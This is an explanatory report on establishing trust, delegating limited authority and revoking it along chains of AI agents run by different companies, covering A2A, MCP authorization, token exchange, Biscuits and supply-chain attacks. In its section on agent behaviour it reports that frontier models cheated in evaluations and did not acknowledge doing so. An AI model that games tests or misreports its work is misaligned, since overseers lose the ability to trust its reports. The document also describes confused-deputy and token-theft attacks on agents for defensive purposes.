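To verify a signed card, the buyer's software removes the signature and any default values, puts the rest into a standard form, and checks the signature against the signer's public key. This catches an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address to redirect orders. But a signature can include a web address where the software can fetch the key. An impostor could replace the whole card, sign it with a new key and give the address of that key. Software that doesn't check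 whose key it is would then accept the signature. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, warns that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish whose card it is.

The buyer can prevent the substitution by storing the supplier's key when it approves the supplier, which A2A permits but doesn't require. The buyer should also check every copy of the card. *Card signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes a client that verifies cards from registries and saved files as well as those it fetches itself. The client also checks the extended card, a longer version that some agents give to logged-in clients, before replacing the public card with it.

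The buyer's agent checks the certificate of the supplier's server, much as a browser checks a website, and the supplier's agent checks the buyer's credentials. A2A issues no identities and relies on ordinary web security for both checks. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate for the supplier's domain, like those from DigiNotar, could therefore present a false card and take the buyer's order.

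Once connected, the buyer's agent sends a message asking for 2,000 valves by Thursday. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task with an ID that both sides use from then on. If it needs approval for the $600 handling charge, it marks the task as requiring authorization and explains what it needs. The buyer's agent can approve, negotiate or refuse.

An agent in the middle of a chain can pass such a request to its own client, so the warehouse's request can travel through the carrier and the supplier to the buyer, with a separate task at each hop. The explanation must describe the authorization, but A2A does not require it to name the agent that first asked, so the buyer may see only a request from the supplier. If the approval is a credential, it should go directly to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel, because any agent that relayed it might be able to read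 it. Ghumare adds that an approval given during one interruption should not carry over to later messages on the same task, so approving the $600 wouldn't authorize a second charge.

The result arrives as an artifact, which can contain text, files or structured data. Encryption shows the buyer that the artifact came from the supplier's server and that nobody altered it in transit. But if the artifact includes a delivery note with the pallets' weight, the buyer can't tell whether the warehouse wrote that figure or the supplier's agent changed it.

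For long tasks, the supplier's agent can send updates to a web address that the buyer provides. A2A is inconsistent about how the buyer should check these updates. One passage requires clients to match the task ID to a task they expect and only recommends verifying the sender, while another does the reverse. The buyer should do both, or somebody who discovers the address could send a false notice that the valves have shipped.

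### MCP's rules for tokens

Suppose the buyer puts its dock schedule behind an MCP server and lets the supplier's agent book slots there. MCP's current rules come from the July 28, 2026 release, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls the protocol's fifth. They are based on OAuth, a widely used system for granting access without sharing a password. MCP requires OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft.

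Authorization is optional in MCP, so a developer can comply with the protocol and still leave the dock schedule open to anyone who can reach it. The Trust Over IP Foundation's *TSP-Enabled AI Agent Protocols* cites scans of nearly 2,000 MCP servers exposed to the internet, in which every server the researchers verified lacked authentication.

If the buyer does protect the server, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

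1. The supplier's agent asks for a slot without a token. The dock server refuses and says where to find a file about access.
2. The file names the authorization server, which issues tokens for the dock schedule.
3. The supplier's agent asks that server for a token and must name the dock schedule as its intended recipient.
4. The authorization server obtains a user's consent if necessary and issues the token.
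5. The supplier's agent sends the token with every request. The dock server must check each time that the token is valid and that the dock server is its intended recipient.

The recipient check limits the harm from a stolen token. MCP uses bearer tokens, which NIST warned can be used by anyone who holds them, but a thief could use this one only at the dock schedule. The protection is weaker if the authorization server doesn't support naming a recipient, though the supplier's agent must still name one and the dock server must still reject any token it can't confirm was meant for it.

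An agent's permissions can also accumulate. If the supplier's agent can read the schedule but tries to book a slot, the dock server should reply with the name of the missing permission. The agent then requests a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This avoids repeated approvals, but after a few months of varied work the agent may hold more authority than any single delivery needs.

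Now suppose the dock server needs a gate code from the buyer's security system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the supplier's token. The server must get a separate token from whatever authority protects the security system.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains what can go wrong without the ban. If the security system accepted tokens meant for the dock schedule, the supplier's agent could ask it for gate codes directly, avoiding any limit the dock server places on requests. The security system's log might attribute the dock server's requests to the supplier's agent, misleading anyone investigating a theft. A criminal who broke into the dock server could also use any token it had received to get into the security system.

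Under the ban, the security system can verify only that the dock server requested the code. Verifying that the request began with the supplier requires a token designed to carry authority over several hops. The dock server can also still be a confused deputy. If its own token allows it to fetch any gate code, it might fetch one for a supplier that has no delivery that day. The buyer can enforce the ban on its own servers, but it can't see whether the supplier forwards tokens among the systems behind the supplier's agent.

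The July revision also tightened the rules for the credentials an agent uses to register for tokens. An agent must not reuse them with a different authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a supplier whose forty customers each run their own server needs forty sets. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes this as one of six refinements based on established OAuth practice, and finds that together they make a system less likely to accept a credential from the wrong authority.

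### What the buyer learns about the carrier

When the supplier's agent books a truck, it starts a second A2A exchange in which it is the client and the carrier's agent is the server. The buyer, which takes no part in this exchange, sees the supplier's card, the status of its own task and any result. It doesn't see the carrier's card, what the supplier's agent told the carrier about the buyer, or whether the carrier's agent has brought in a warehouse. A supplier that drives its own trucks could send the buyer the same messages as one that relies on three other companies' agents.

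Neither A2A nor MCP's authorization rules require the supplier to disclose subcontracted agents. A2A leans toward nondisclosure, since one of its guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools. A supplier may want this privacy if it has negotiated good freight rates and doesn't want its customers to know which carrier offers them.

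The buyer learns more if the carrier's agent contacts it directly to ask for the unloading slot. The buyer can then fetch the carrier's card and check the signature and the certificate, which would show that the agent comes from the carrier's domain. Nothing in the card connects the carrier to the valve order, so the buyer still has to ask the supplier.

Companies can add their own features to A2A through extensions. The buyer and the supplier could write one that attaches to each result a list of the agents that worked on it. But an agent that doesn't support a requested extension should normally ignore the request and carry on with the task, so the buyer could ask for the list and receive its valves without one. The buyer's software would have to check the supplier's card for the extension before placing the order, and treat a missing list as a breach of the agreement. An empty list could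 still mean either that the supplier used no other agents or that its agent left them out.

### Who an agent is and how it behaves

A card or certificate might support four claims about the carrier's agent: who operates it, what it can do, which model runs it, and how it behaves. Only the operator is easy to check. If the buyer has the carrier's key from a reliable source, or trusts the authority that issued the carrier's certificate, it can verify that the agent represents the carrier's domain. The buyer can then look up the company that owns the domain and decide whether to deal with it.

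The card's "skills" field describes what the agent can do using only names, descriptions, tags and examples. Ghumare points out that A2A gives skills no fixed meaning, so matching a job to an agent still takes a language model or a table written by hand. Two carriers may both list "freight booking" even though only one of them includes customs paperwork. A signature proves that the carrier published the description, which could still be wrong. The buyer can test a skill by giving the agent a small job.

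The card's required fields don't include the language model. The carrier sets the card's version number, and specification.website advises operators to change it when they change an agent's skills, addresses or capabilities, but doesn't mention the model. The carrier could therefore swap the model without changing the card, its signature or the certificate, and every check so far would still pass.

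The swap could greatly change the agent's behavior. In Microsoft's simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the kind of false claims that led two small open models to pay more to dishonest businesses. A carrier that moved to a smaller model to save money could make its agent easier to deceive without changing anything on its card.

A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, meaning that a model exploited a task or its environment instead of doing the work as intended. The news site CyberScoop reported that the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, which the researchers attributed to training methods. The models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, so the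 buyer would learn little by asking the carrier's agent whether it follows the rules.

The buyer could instead send the agent test jobs from time to time. Suppose, for illustration, that each test gives the agent a chance to cheat and that the results are independent. If the carrier had switched to a model that cheats 60% of the time, the chance that five tests would expose at least one case is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If the rate had only risen from 1% to 8%, five tests would show no cheating about two thirds of the time, and the buyer would need 36 for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The old model would also have produced at least one case in 36 tests about 30% of the time. Tests can catch a drastic change, but the buyer depends on the carrier to report a moderate one.

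### Proposals to fill the gaps

A2A and MCP are published specifications in wide use, and OpenID Federation is a finished standard. The proposals to add what A2A and MCP lack are at a much earlier stage.

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of each trust domain. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft from March, meant to inform rather than to set a standard, and that version was due to expire on September 16. In the proposed design, the supplier's agent gives a gateway its token and states its intended action. The gateway checks the request against policy and exchanges the token for one that works only in the buyer's domain and permits only what the task needs. Before acting, the buyer's side checks whether the credentials have been revoked. A separate service can keep records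 that are hard to alter.

King and colleagues' framework would improve on current practice in two ways. An agent would have to prove that it holds the secret key behind its credential, so a stolen copy of the credential would be useless by itself. Credentials would also have to distinguish the agent from the principal it acts for. But the framework sets requirements without defining a protocol and allows several credential formats, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's credentials. It also doesn't require a credential to identify the agent's model.

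The Trust Over IP Foundation, a nonprofit that works on digital identity, proposes adding a new layer, the Trust Spanning Protocol, beneath A2A and MCP. Its specification is a draft of version 1.0 and has no approval date. Each agent would have a lasting identifier, tied to keys that its controller manages, and would sign every message. The warehouse's signature could then stay with the pallet weight as it passed through the carrier and the supplier. The buyer would know if either had changed the number, but would still have to weigh the pallets to find out whether it was right.

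The foundation overstates part of its case against existing systems when it argues that federation can't scale to open networks of agents because it requires agreements between pairs of organizations. OpenID Federation and eduGAIN both work without such agreements. The foundation's claim that neither A2A nor MCP protects data after it leaves the connection is better supported. A signed record of each change of model could reveal a model swap, which lasting identifiers would not.

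Registries could help the buyer find agents, but A2A has no standard one. The specification mentions curated catalogs without defining who should run them or what they should check. King and colleagues would require registries to authenticate everyone who adds an entry, and would have agents treat registry addresses as untrusted until they verify them.

A registry could also issue certificates, as in the IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August. *A2A Trust* warns that if an agent's certificate allows it to issue further certificates, the agent can create new agents without the registry's approval. This mistake would be difficult to detect because every signature would still be valid. A carrier's agent could create fifty apparently legitimate agents this way, which is one more reason for the buyer to count requests per company instead of per agent.

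Another individual draft posted with the IETF would let an agent choose which parts of its card to reveal in each interaction. The carrier could show the buyer its unloading services and keep the rest private. The draft is also meant to stop outsiders from linking an agent's activity in different places. That protects the carrier's business, but it conflicts with proposals for a reputation that follows an agent between organizations, because two buyers can't share what they learned about an agent if they can't tell they dealt with the same one.

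NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity and advice on tokens. Neither is a standard, and a supplier can ignore both.

The buyer can ask its supplier for some of this without a new standard. Their contract can require cards signed with a key that the two have exchanged, the names of any subcontracted agents, and notice before the supplier changes its agent's model. It can also require the supplier to demand the same of the carrier, although the buyer will have to take the supplier's word that it did.

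## Passing limited authority along a chain of agents and taking it back

If the supplier's agent adds the warehouse's handling charge to the buyer's invoice just because the warehouse's agent asked, it is acting as a confused deputy, an old kind of security failure. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in one of Tymshare's directories, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had authority to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

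The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy found no faulty line of code to correct, and a check for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. His solution was the capability, a credential that identifies a particular thing and authorizes its holder to use it. A customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and would have none for the billing file.

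In the valve order, the supplier's agent should add a charge only if the request carries the authority for it. If the warehouse's agent has no credential that permits the charge, the supplier's agent should ask the buyer instead of using its own permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A document that an agent reads may supply facts for its decisions, but it doesn't gain the power to approve anything just because the agent reads it.

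### Recording who acted for whom

Many agents have no credentials of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having separate identities. The others ran them on shared keys or on credentials that belonged to people.

*RFC 8693*, the internet standard for OAuth token exchange by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates the buyer's purchasing manager, a booking service can't tell them apart, and its log shows only that the manager booked a truck at 3 a.m. Under delegation, the token names the manager as its subject and the agent as its actor, so the log can show both.

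Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. It suits the buyer's dock server, which needs a gate code from the security system but, under MCP's rules, may not forward the supplier's token:

1. The dock server sends the authorization server the token it received, which shows whom it is acting for, and a token of its own, which identifies it as the actor.
2. It names the security system as the place where it will use the new token, and lists the permissions it wants.
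3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy. The original token may itself name the parties that can act for its subject.
4. If everything is in order, the authorization server issues a token for the security system that names both the subject and the actor.

If the dock server leaves out its own token, the exchange can produce only impersonation.

Each further exchange can add an actor to the record. After three exchanges, a token that began with the buyer's manager might contain these entries:

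| Entry | Party | May the receiving service use it to decide on access? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Buyer's purchasing manager | Yes |
| Current actor | Warehouse's agent | Yes |
| Previous actor | Carrier's agent | No |
| Actor before that | Supplier's agent | No |

Jones and colleagues describe prior actors as "informational only". If the buyer has banned the carrier, the authorization server can refuse to issue this token, but a service that follows the standard can't reject the token on the grounds that the carrier appears in its history. The standard also allows but doesn't require the new token to have narrower permissions than the old one.

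The history is weak evidence in any case. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* warns that the entries have no separate signatures, so an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine their entries into a chain that never existed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, proposes common rules for extending and checking such a history. It offers several versions, partly because companies may not want to disclose every actor.

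### Crossing from one company's systems to another's

Each company in the valve order has its own authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, explain how to connect them. Suppose the supplier's agent wants to book an unloading slot:

1. It asks the supplier's authorization server for a grant addressed to the buyer's authorization server.
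2. The supplier's server checks the request and signs the grant. The grant in the draft's example lasts one minute.
3. The supplier's agent presents the grant to the buyer's server.
4. The buyer's server checks the signature, confirms that the grant is addressed to it, and identifies the subject. If it can't identify the subject, it must refuse.
5. The buyer's server issues a token for the dock schedule.

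The draft recommends that a grant name only one receiving server. Otherwise the buyer's server could take a grant it received from the supplier's agent and present it to a third company. The buyer's server should also not give the supplier's agent a refresh token, a credential for obtaining new tokens later, because the agent could then keep renewing its access to the dock schedule after the supplier had ended its session.

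In a longer chain, the companies repeat the procedure each time authority passes from one company to another. If the carrier's agent books the slot as part of a job for the supplier, the buyer's server receives a grant from the carrier's server, so it must already accept the carrier's keys. It also depends on the carrier for its information about the supplier, because each server along the way may add, change or remove details. It makes sense to allow these changes, because a user may have different names at two companies, and a bank may want to tell a payment firm a customer's transaction limit without revealing the type of account. But the buyer can't treat the grant it receives as proof of what happened earlier in the chain.

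By August 2026, the draft was in the queue for publication as a proposed internet standard.

### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

In token exchange, an agent has to contact a server whenever it wants a narrower token. Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens that a holder can narrow offline.

A macaroon does this with a keyed hash, a function H that is easy to compute with a key but infeasible to reverse. The buyer's server chooses a secret key k and an identifier for the token, then computes s₀ = H(k, identifier). To add a restriction r₁, such as an expiry date, it computes s₁ = H(s₀, r₁) and gives the supplier's agent the identifier, r₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The supplier's agent can add its own restriction r₂ by computing s₂ = H(s₁, r₂), then pass on the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.

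The carrier's agent can add a third restriction in the same way. To remove r₂, it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. When it presents the token, the buyer's server starts from k, repeats the calculation, and checks that the result matches and that every restriction holds. The supplier's agent still has its own, broader token, so r₂ limits only the carrier and anyone the carrier passes the token to.

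Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. This hardly matters if only the buyer's payment service checks them. But a carrier might want to check a budget before it sends a truck, and the buyer wouldn't want the carrier to be able to create budgets.

Biscuits solve this with public-key signatures, so the carrier can check a budget without being able to create one. Each restriction goes into a signed block, and later holders can add new blocks but not alter existing ones. Blocks can also contain more complicated rules written in Datalog, a logic language.

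### Spending 5,000 euros by Friday

Suppose the buyer gives the supplier's agent a token that lets it spend up to 5,000 euros on freight by Friday. The supplier's agent adds a block for the carrier's agent that limits each booking to 1,200 euros and forbids further delegation. The buyer's payment service checks every block before it pays.

| Request | Buyer's block: 5,000 euros, by Friday | Supplier's block: carrier only, 1,200 euros per booking, no further delegation | Result |
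|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier books a ferry for 1,100 euros on Thursday | Pass | Pass | Paid |
| Carrier books a ferry for 1,500 euros on Thursday | Pass | Fail: over 1,200 euros | Refused |
| Carrier adds a block that lets the warehouse spend 300 euros | Pass | Fail: further delegation | Refused |
| Carrier books a ferry for 1,100 euros on Saturday | Fail: too late | Pass | Refused |

The carrier can't raise the spending limit by adding a block that allows 2,000 euros. The payment service requires a booking to satisfy every block, so the 1,500-euro ferry booking still fails because it exceeds the supplier's limit.

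The ban on further delegation works only if the token is tied to the carrier's key. With a bearer token, the carrier's agent could give the warehouse's agent a copy.

The warehouse's agent could still ask the carrier's agent to spend the 300 euros for it. The carrier would sign that request itself, so the request would pass every check in the table. This is the confused deputy again, and no restriction in the token can prevent it if that kind of expense is permitted. The buyer would have to tie the budget to particular payees or ask for evidence of what each payment was for.

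### Why a total needs a shared count

Suppose the supplier uses two carriers and gives each a sub-token for 3,000 euros. Each sub-token is valid because its amount is within the buyer's limit, but together the carriers can spend 6,000 euros, which is more than the limit allows. A single sub-token can cause the same problem if it is used for five bookings at 1,200 euros each, which also total 6,000 euros.

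Neither sub-token contains any information about the other, so checking signatures more carefully won't help. Somebody has to keep a count for the original token, and the buyer's payment service is the natural choice because every payment goes through it.

Checking a balance doesn't always prevent overspending. If two requests for 3,000 euros arrive at the same moment, the service might read a balance of 5,000 for both and approve both. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an atomic reservation, in which the service checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. After the first reservation only 2,000 euros remain, so the second request fails. The service then issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The credential contains a hash of details such as the payer, the payee and the amount, so nobody can use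 an approval for 1,100 euros to pay 1,101.

Under this arrangement, agents can still create sub-tokens offline but need a connection to spend. This matters little for payments, which need a connection anyway. It matters more if several companies accept the token directly. A ferry operator and a trucking firm might each approve 3,000 euros without either seeing the total.

The supplier could instead split the budget into 3,000 and 2,000 euros and let each carrier spend its share once. Spending would then stay within the budget without a shared count, but the buyer would have to trust the supplier to divide the money correctly, and neither carrier could use what the other left unspent.

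### What the designs of 2026 have demonstrated

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is the most complete of these designs for a chain that crosses companies, and it has working code. It builds on Biscuits and adds ways to look up agents' keys and carry the tokens over A2A and MCP. Each delegation must name the next agent, state a purpose, and stay within the limits of the one before. By default, a chain can contain at most three delegations.

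Prakash tested the software with 600 attacks, 100 each of six types. The types included widening a permission, using an expired token, tampering with a token, delegating beyond the permitted depth, and delegating without a stated purpose. AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six types, and a system with no authentication stopped none.

These results show that the software enforces its own rules. The ordinary token failed on depth and purpose because it has no rules about either. Prakash didn't test overspending through several sub-tokens. AIP doesn't prevent this because its budgets cap each token separately, so the software around it must add up the spending. A thief can also reuse a stolen token before it expires unless the connection has its own protections.

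Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Nearly all the rest was the language model's running time. A token with five delegations was less than 2.5 kilobytes. But the test had only ten runs on one computer, and Prakash has not yet tested AIP in production or over the networks between companies.

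Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put the record of delegations in a central graph instead of in tokens. An agent may use a resource only if:

- some person has permission to use it,
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and
- the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system grants an agent access only if all three conditions hold. They also describe a depth limit K, where K = 0 forbids further delegation and K = 1 allows one more step, but only sketch how to implement it. Their speed tests covered 13 simulated workplaces, the largest with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, though the average check in the largest workplaces took about twice as long as it did without agents.

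The drawback for the valve order is that every agent must be able to reach one central, trusted system. A conglomerate that owned all four firms could run that system, and perhaps a federation's operator could too. Four independent companies would first have to agree on who controls the graph.

Two other proposals have no test results. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper that separates reputation from trust, also proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens" based on macaroons, but according to Prakash it has no implementation. *Provable Authority* is a company's description of its own architecture and has no evaluation section. Its atomic reservation would still fill the gap that AIP leaves, and a buyer could combine the two by checking an AIP-style token first and then reserving the money.

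### Can anyone prove authority at the third hop?

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which person had authorized which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth hop. In the valve order, the warehouse's requests are the first without such proof.

This still appears to be true in late 2026. In their November survey, Zhou and Zhang say that MCP and A2A standardize authentication between endpoints and fairly coarse permissions, while finer control over delegated authority comes from research systems, including AIP. The identity chaining draft is closer to wide use, but it lets each company's server rewrite the history. A few companies may have private arrangements that do better, since Biscuit software is available in several programming languages. But Prakash notes that two companies that adopt Biscuits separately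 have no common way to identify each other's agents or exchange the tokens.

So the cryptography exists, but the four companies have not adopted a common set of rules. Even if they did, the proof would lead back to a key, and AIP allows either a person or a system to sign the first block. If the buyer's purchasing software signs it automatically, the chain shows that the software authorized the warehouse, but not that any employee decided to.

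### Taking authority back

Suppose the buyer learns on Wednesday that the carrier's agent is misbehaving and wants to withdraw that agent's authority before Friday. Canceling the supplier's original token may not be enough. Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking one doesn't generally revoke the other. With offline tokens, the buyer may not know which sub-tokens exist. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem.

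The simplest protection is to make tokens expire quickly. Suppose a thief copies the carrier's token just after it is issued, and nobody can cancel it. Until it expires, the thief can book one 1,200-euro ferry a minute or read one record a second from the dock schedule.

| What the thief can do | Ten-minute token | One-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Read records, with no other limit | 600 records | 86,400 records |
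| Read records, with a limit of 20 uses | 20 records | 20 records |
| Book ferries, with no shared total | 12,000 euros | 1,728,000 euros |
| Book ferries, with a shared total of 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

The shorter lifetime reduces the exposure by a factor of 144 if nothing else limits the thief. But with a shared total it saves no money, because the thief can spend the whole 5,000 euros in five bookings before even the ten-minute token expires. South recommends limiting the number of uses as well as the time, for much the same reason.

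Token lifetimes can also add up along a chain. Suppose each agent exchanges its token for the next agent's just before its own expires, and every new token lasts 10 minutes. If the buyer stops renewing the supplier's token, the supplier's authority can last up to 10 more minutes, the carrier's nearly 20 and the warehouse's nearly 30. With one-day tokens, the warehouse could keep its authority for almost three days. An authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces. AIP avoids the problem because a later block can't extend an earlier expiry time.

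Prakash recommends token lifetimes of under an hour. The current version of AIP does not enforce revocation in software, so short lifetimes are its main defense. But an agent with ten-minute tokens needs 144 of them a day, and it may have to stop in the middle of a job if the server that issues them goes down.

A service can instead check with the issuer, before acting, that a token is still valid. Revocation can then take effect almost immediately, but the check adds a delay, and the service must decide what to do if the issuer doesn't answer. Blackburn and colleagues accept a recent stored answer for routine transactions but require a live one for risky ones. The buyer might book an unloading slot using a five-minute-old answer, but refuse to release a gate code without a new one.

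The third option is for the issuer to announce the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a standard way to send each other security events. Companies can use one protocol built on it, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, to report that an issuer has revoked a token or that somebody has changed a credential. Services must subscribe to receive these events, but they then don't have to keep asking the issuer for updates. If the buyer exchanges signals with the supplier but not with the carrier or the warehouse, the supplier must pass the news on.

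Whether the buyer can enforce a revocation alone therefore depends on where the chain's agents use their authority. If every payment and slot booking goes through the buyer's own systems, the buyer can block the carrier there without anyone's help. But if the supplier has given the carrier's agent access to its customer records, only the supplier can end that access. A buyer that keeps its valuable resources behind its own checks depends much less on other companies to act on a revocation.

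### Removing one link while others stand

A carrier may have authority from several sources. Suppose the carrier also delivers pipes to the buyer for a second supplier, which has separately authorized it to book slots. If the valve supplier dismisses the carrier, the buyer should stop accepting its bookings for valves but keep accepting those for pipes.

Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats delegations as the edges of a graph. When somebody revokes one edge, an agent keeps its access as long as an independent path to it remains valid. The pipe supplier's path counts because it doesn't run through the valve supplier. If the pipe supplier had received its own authority from the valve supplier, revoking that earlier delegation would remove both.

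The buyer should keep the limits on each path separate. If the valve path allowed the carrier to spend 1,200 euros and the pipe path allowed only slot bookings, the carrier should lose its permission to spend when the valve path is revoked, even if the pipe path remains valid. The software has to find a single valid path that permits the whole request, without combining permissions from several.

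If the buyer suspects that thieves have taken over the carrier's agent, it should block the agent everywhere, because removing only one edge would leave the agent with its authority over the pipes. South adds that revoking an agent's current credentials can leave its registration in place, which might allow it to obtain new ones. To remove an agent permanently, each company must also delete its registration and take it off every access list.

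Ibrahim and Li's central graph makes both kinds of removal simple in principle, because an agent loses access as soon as no valid path remains. They timed additions to the graph, with medians of about 4 to 9 milliseconds, but did not time removals.

### Logs that don't match

After a dispute, the companies may need to work out who authorized what. Each has its own log, and the entries for a single ferry booking might look like this:

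| Company | Time | Reference | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 14:02 local | Job 8813 | Allowed the carrier's agent up to 1,200 euros |
| Carrier | 12:05 UTC | Order V-20 | Booked a ferry for 1,100 euros |
| Buyer | 14:05 local | Token 5c1 | Paid 1,100 euros from the supplier's budget |

A person who knows all three firms could probably match these entries. Software checking 10,000 bookings could not match them reliably, because the entries share no reference and the carrier's clock is two hours behind the others. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard ensures that the logs of three organizations in a chain are consistent or even in compatible formats. They also cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility into communications between agents.

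The credentials add to the mismatch. Every token exchange produces a new token, and identity chaining may give the same user a different name at each company. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across token types. One log might list the carrier's agent as the actor while another records it only as a client of the supplier.

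AIP would put much of the history in one place. A completed token shows who granted the authority, which agents passed it on, what limits each added, and what the last agent reported doing. But the agent that did the work writes that report, and nobody has to countersign it. The stated purpose is also weak evidence because, although AIP rejects an empty purpose field, an agent that wanted to hide something could write "freight" every time.

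Companies may also resist sharing a complete history, because the buyer could learn what the carrier pays for storage, or the warehouse could learn who the carrier's other customers are. For a routine check, two companies could instead compare hashes of the messages they exchanged. Matching hashes would confirm that both had recorded the same message without revealing the rest of either log.

Much of this needs no new protocol. The buyer can assign one reference number to the valve order and require the supplier to include it in every delegation and log entry. It can also require the supplier to record times in UTC and to put the same terms in its contract with the carrier. Each month, the two companies can then pick a completed delivery and try to reconstruct it from their separate logs. If they can't agree on who authorized a 1,100-euro ferry when nothing has gone wrong, they are unlikely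 to agree during a dispute.

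## Examining the software and services a partner's agent depends on

The buyer can write rules for tokens, logs and subcontractors into its contract with the supplier, but the supplier's agent also depends on companies that have no part in the valve order. It runs on one company's language model and perhaps another's agent framework. The framework uses packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries, and those packages use others. The agent also relies on MCP servers and on access to the supplier's email, customer records and other accounts. The buyer chose none of this and may have no way to find out about it.

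Christianson calls this reliance, which passes along a chain even where nobody has granted trust. It adds to the buyer's exposure, meaning the set of organizations whose compromise could harm the buyer and the harm each could do. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an MCP server that used 69 packages. Suppose attackers had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of compromising each package in a given year. They would then have about a 6.7% chance of compromising at least one. If each of the four agents in the valve order used 69 different packages, the chance would be about 24%. If all four used the same 69, the chance would stay at 6.7%, but one compromise could reach all four companies.

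### Three attacks through trusted suppliers

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019. They put malware on the server that built Orion. Whenever a build started, the malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result and, from March 2020, sent it out as a routine update. Customers trusted the signature, which was genuine, and up to 18,000 of them installed the update. The hackers went on to break into a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

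The second attack, which needed no malicious update, went through Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift worked with each company's other systems, often including Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records, so it held OAuth tokens for them. Hackers got into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025, according to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens.

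From August 8 until at least August 18, the hackers used the tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

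Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's tokens on August 20, 12 days after the thefts began. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) pointed out, did not mention that anyone had stolen the tokens. Customers learned of the thefts from Google on August 26. Two days later, Google advised them to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, because the hackers had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts.

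The hackers abused a permission that customers had deliberately granted and then left in place. The harm could also spread to people who had never granted it. If the buyer had once put a password in a support request to the supplier, and the supplier used Drift, the thieves could have found that password through a chat agent the buyer had never heard of.

The third attack was a worm that spread by itself through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. The security company Socket disclosed it on September 15, 2025, and it became known as Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the computer for credentials, sent them to the attacker and posted them publicly on GitHub. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions, which infected the next people to install them. CISA's *Widespread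 Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages but did not identify how the attack began. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) noted that the infected packages included some from CrowdStrike, itself a security company. Researchers traced the first infected package to September 14, so detection took about a day.

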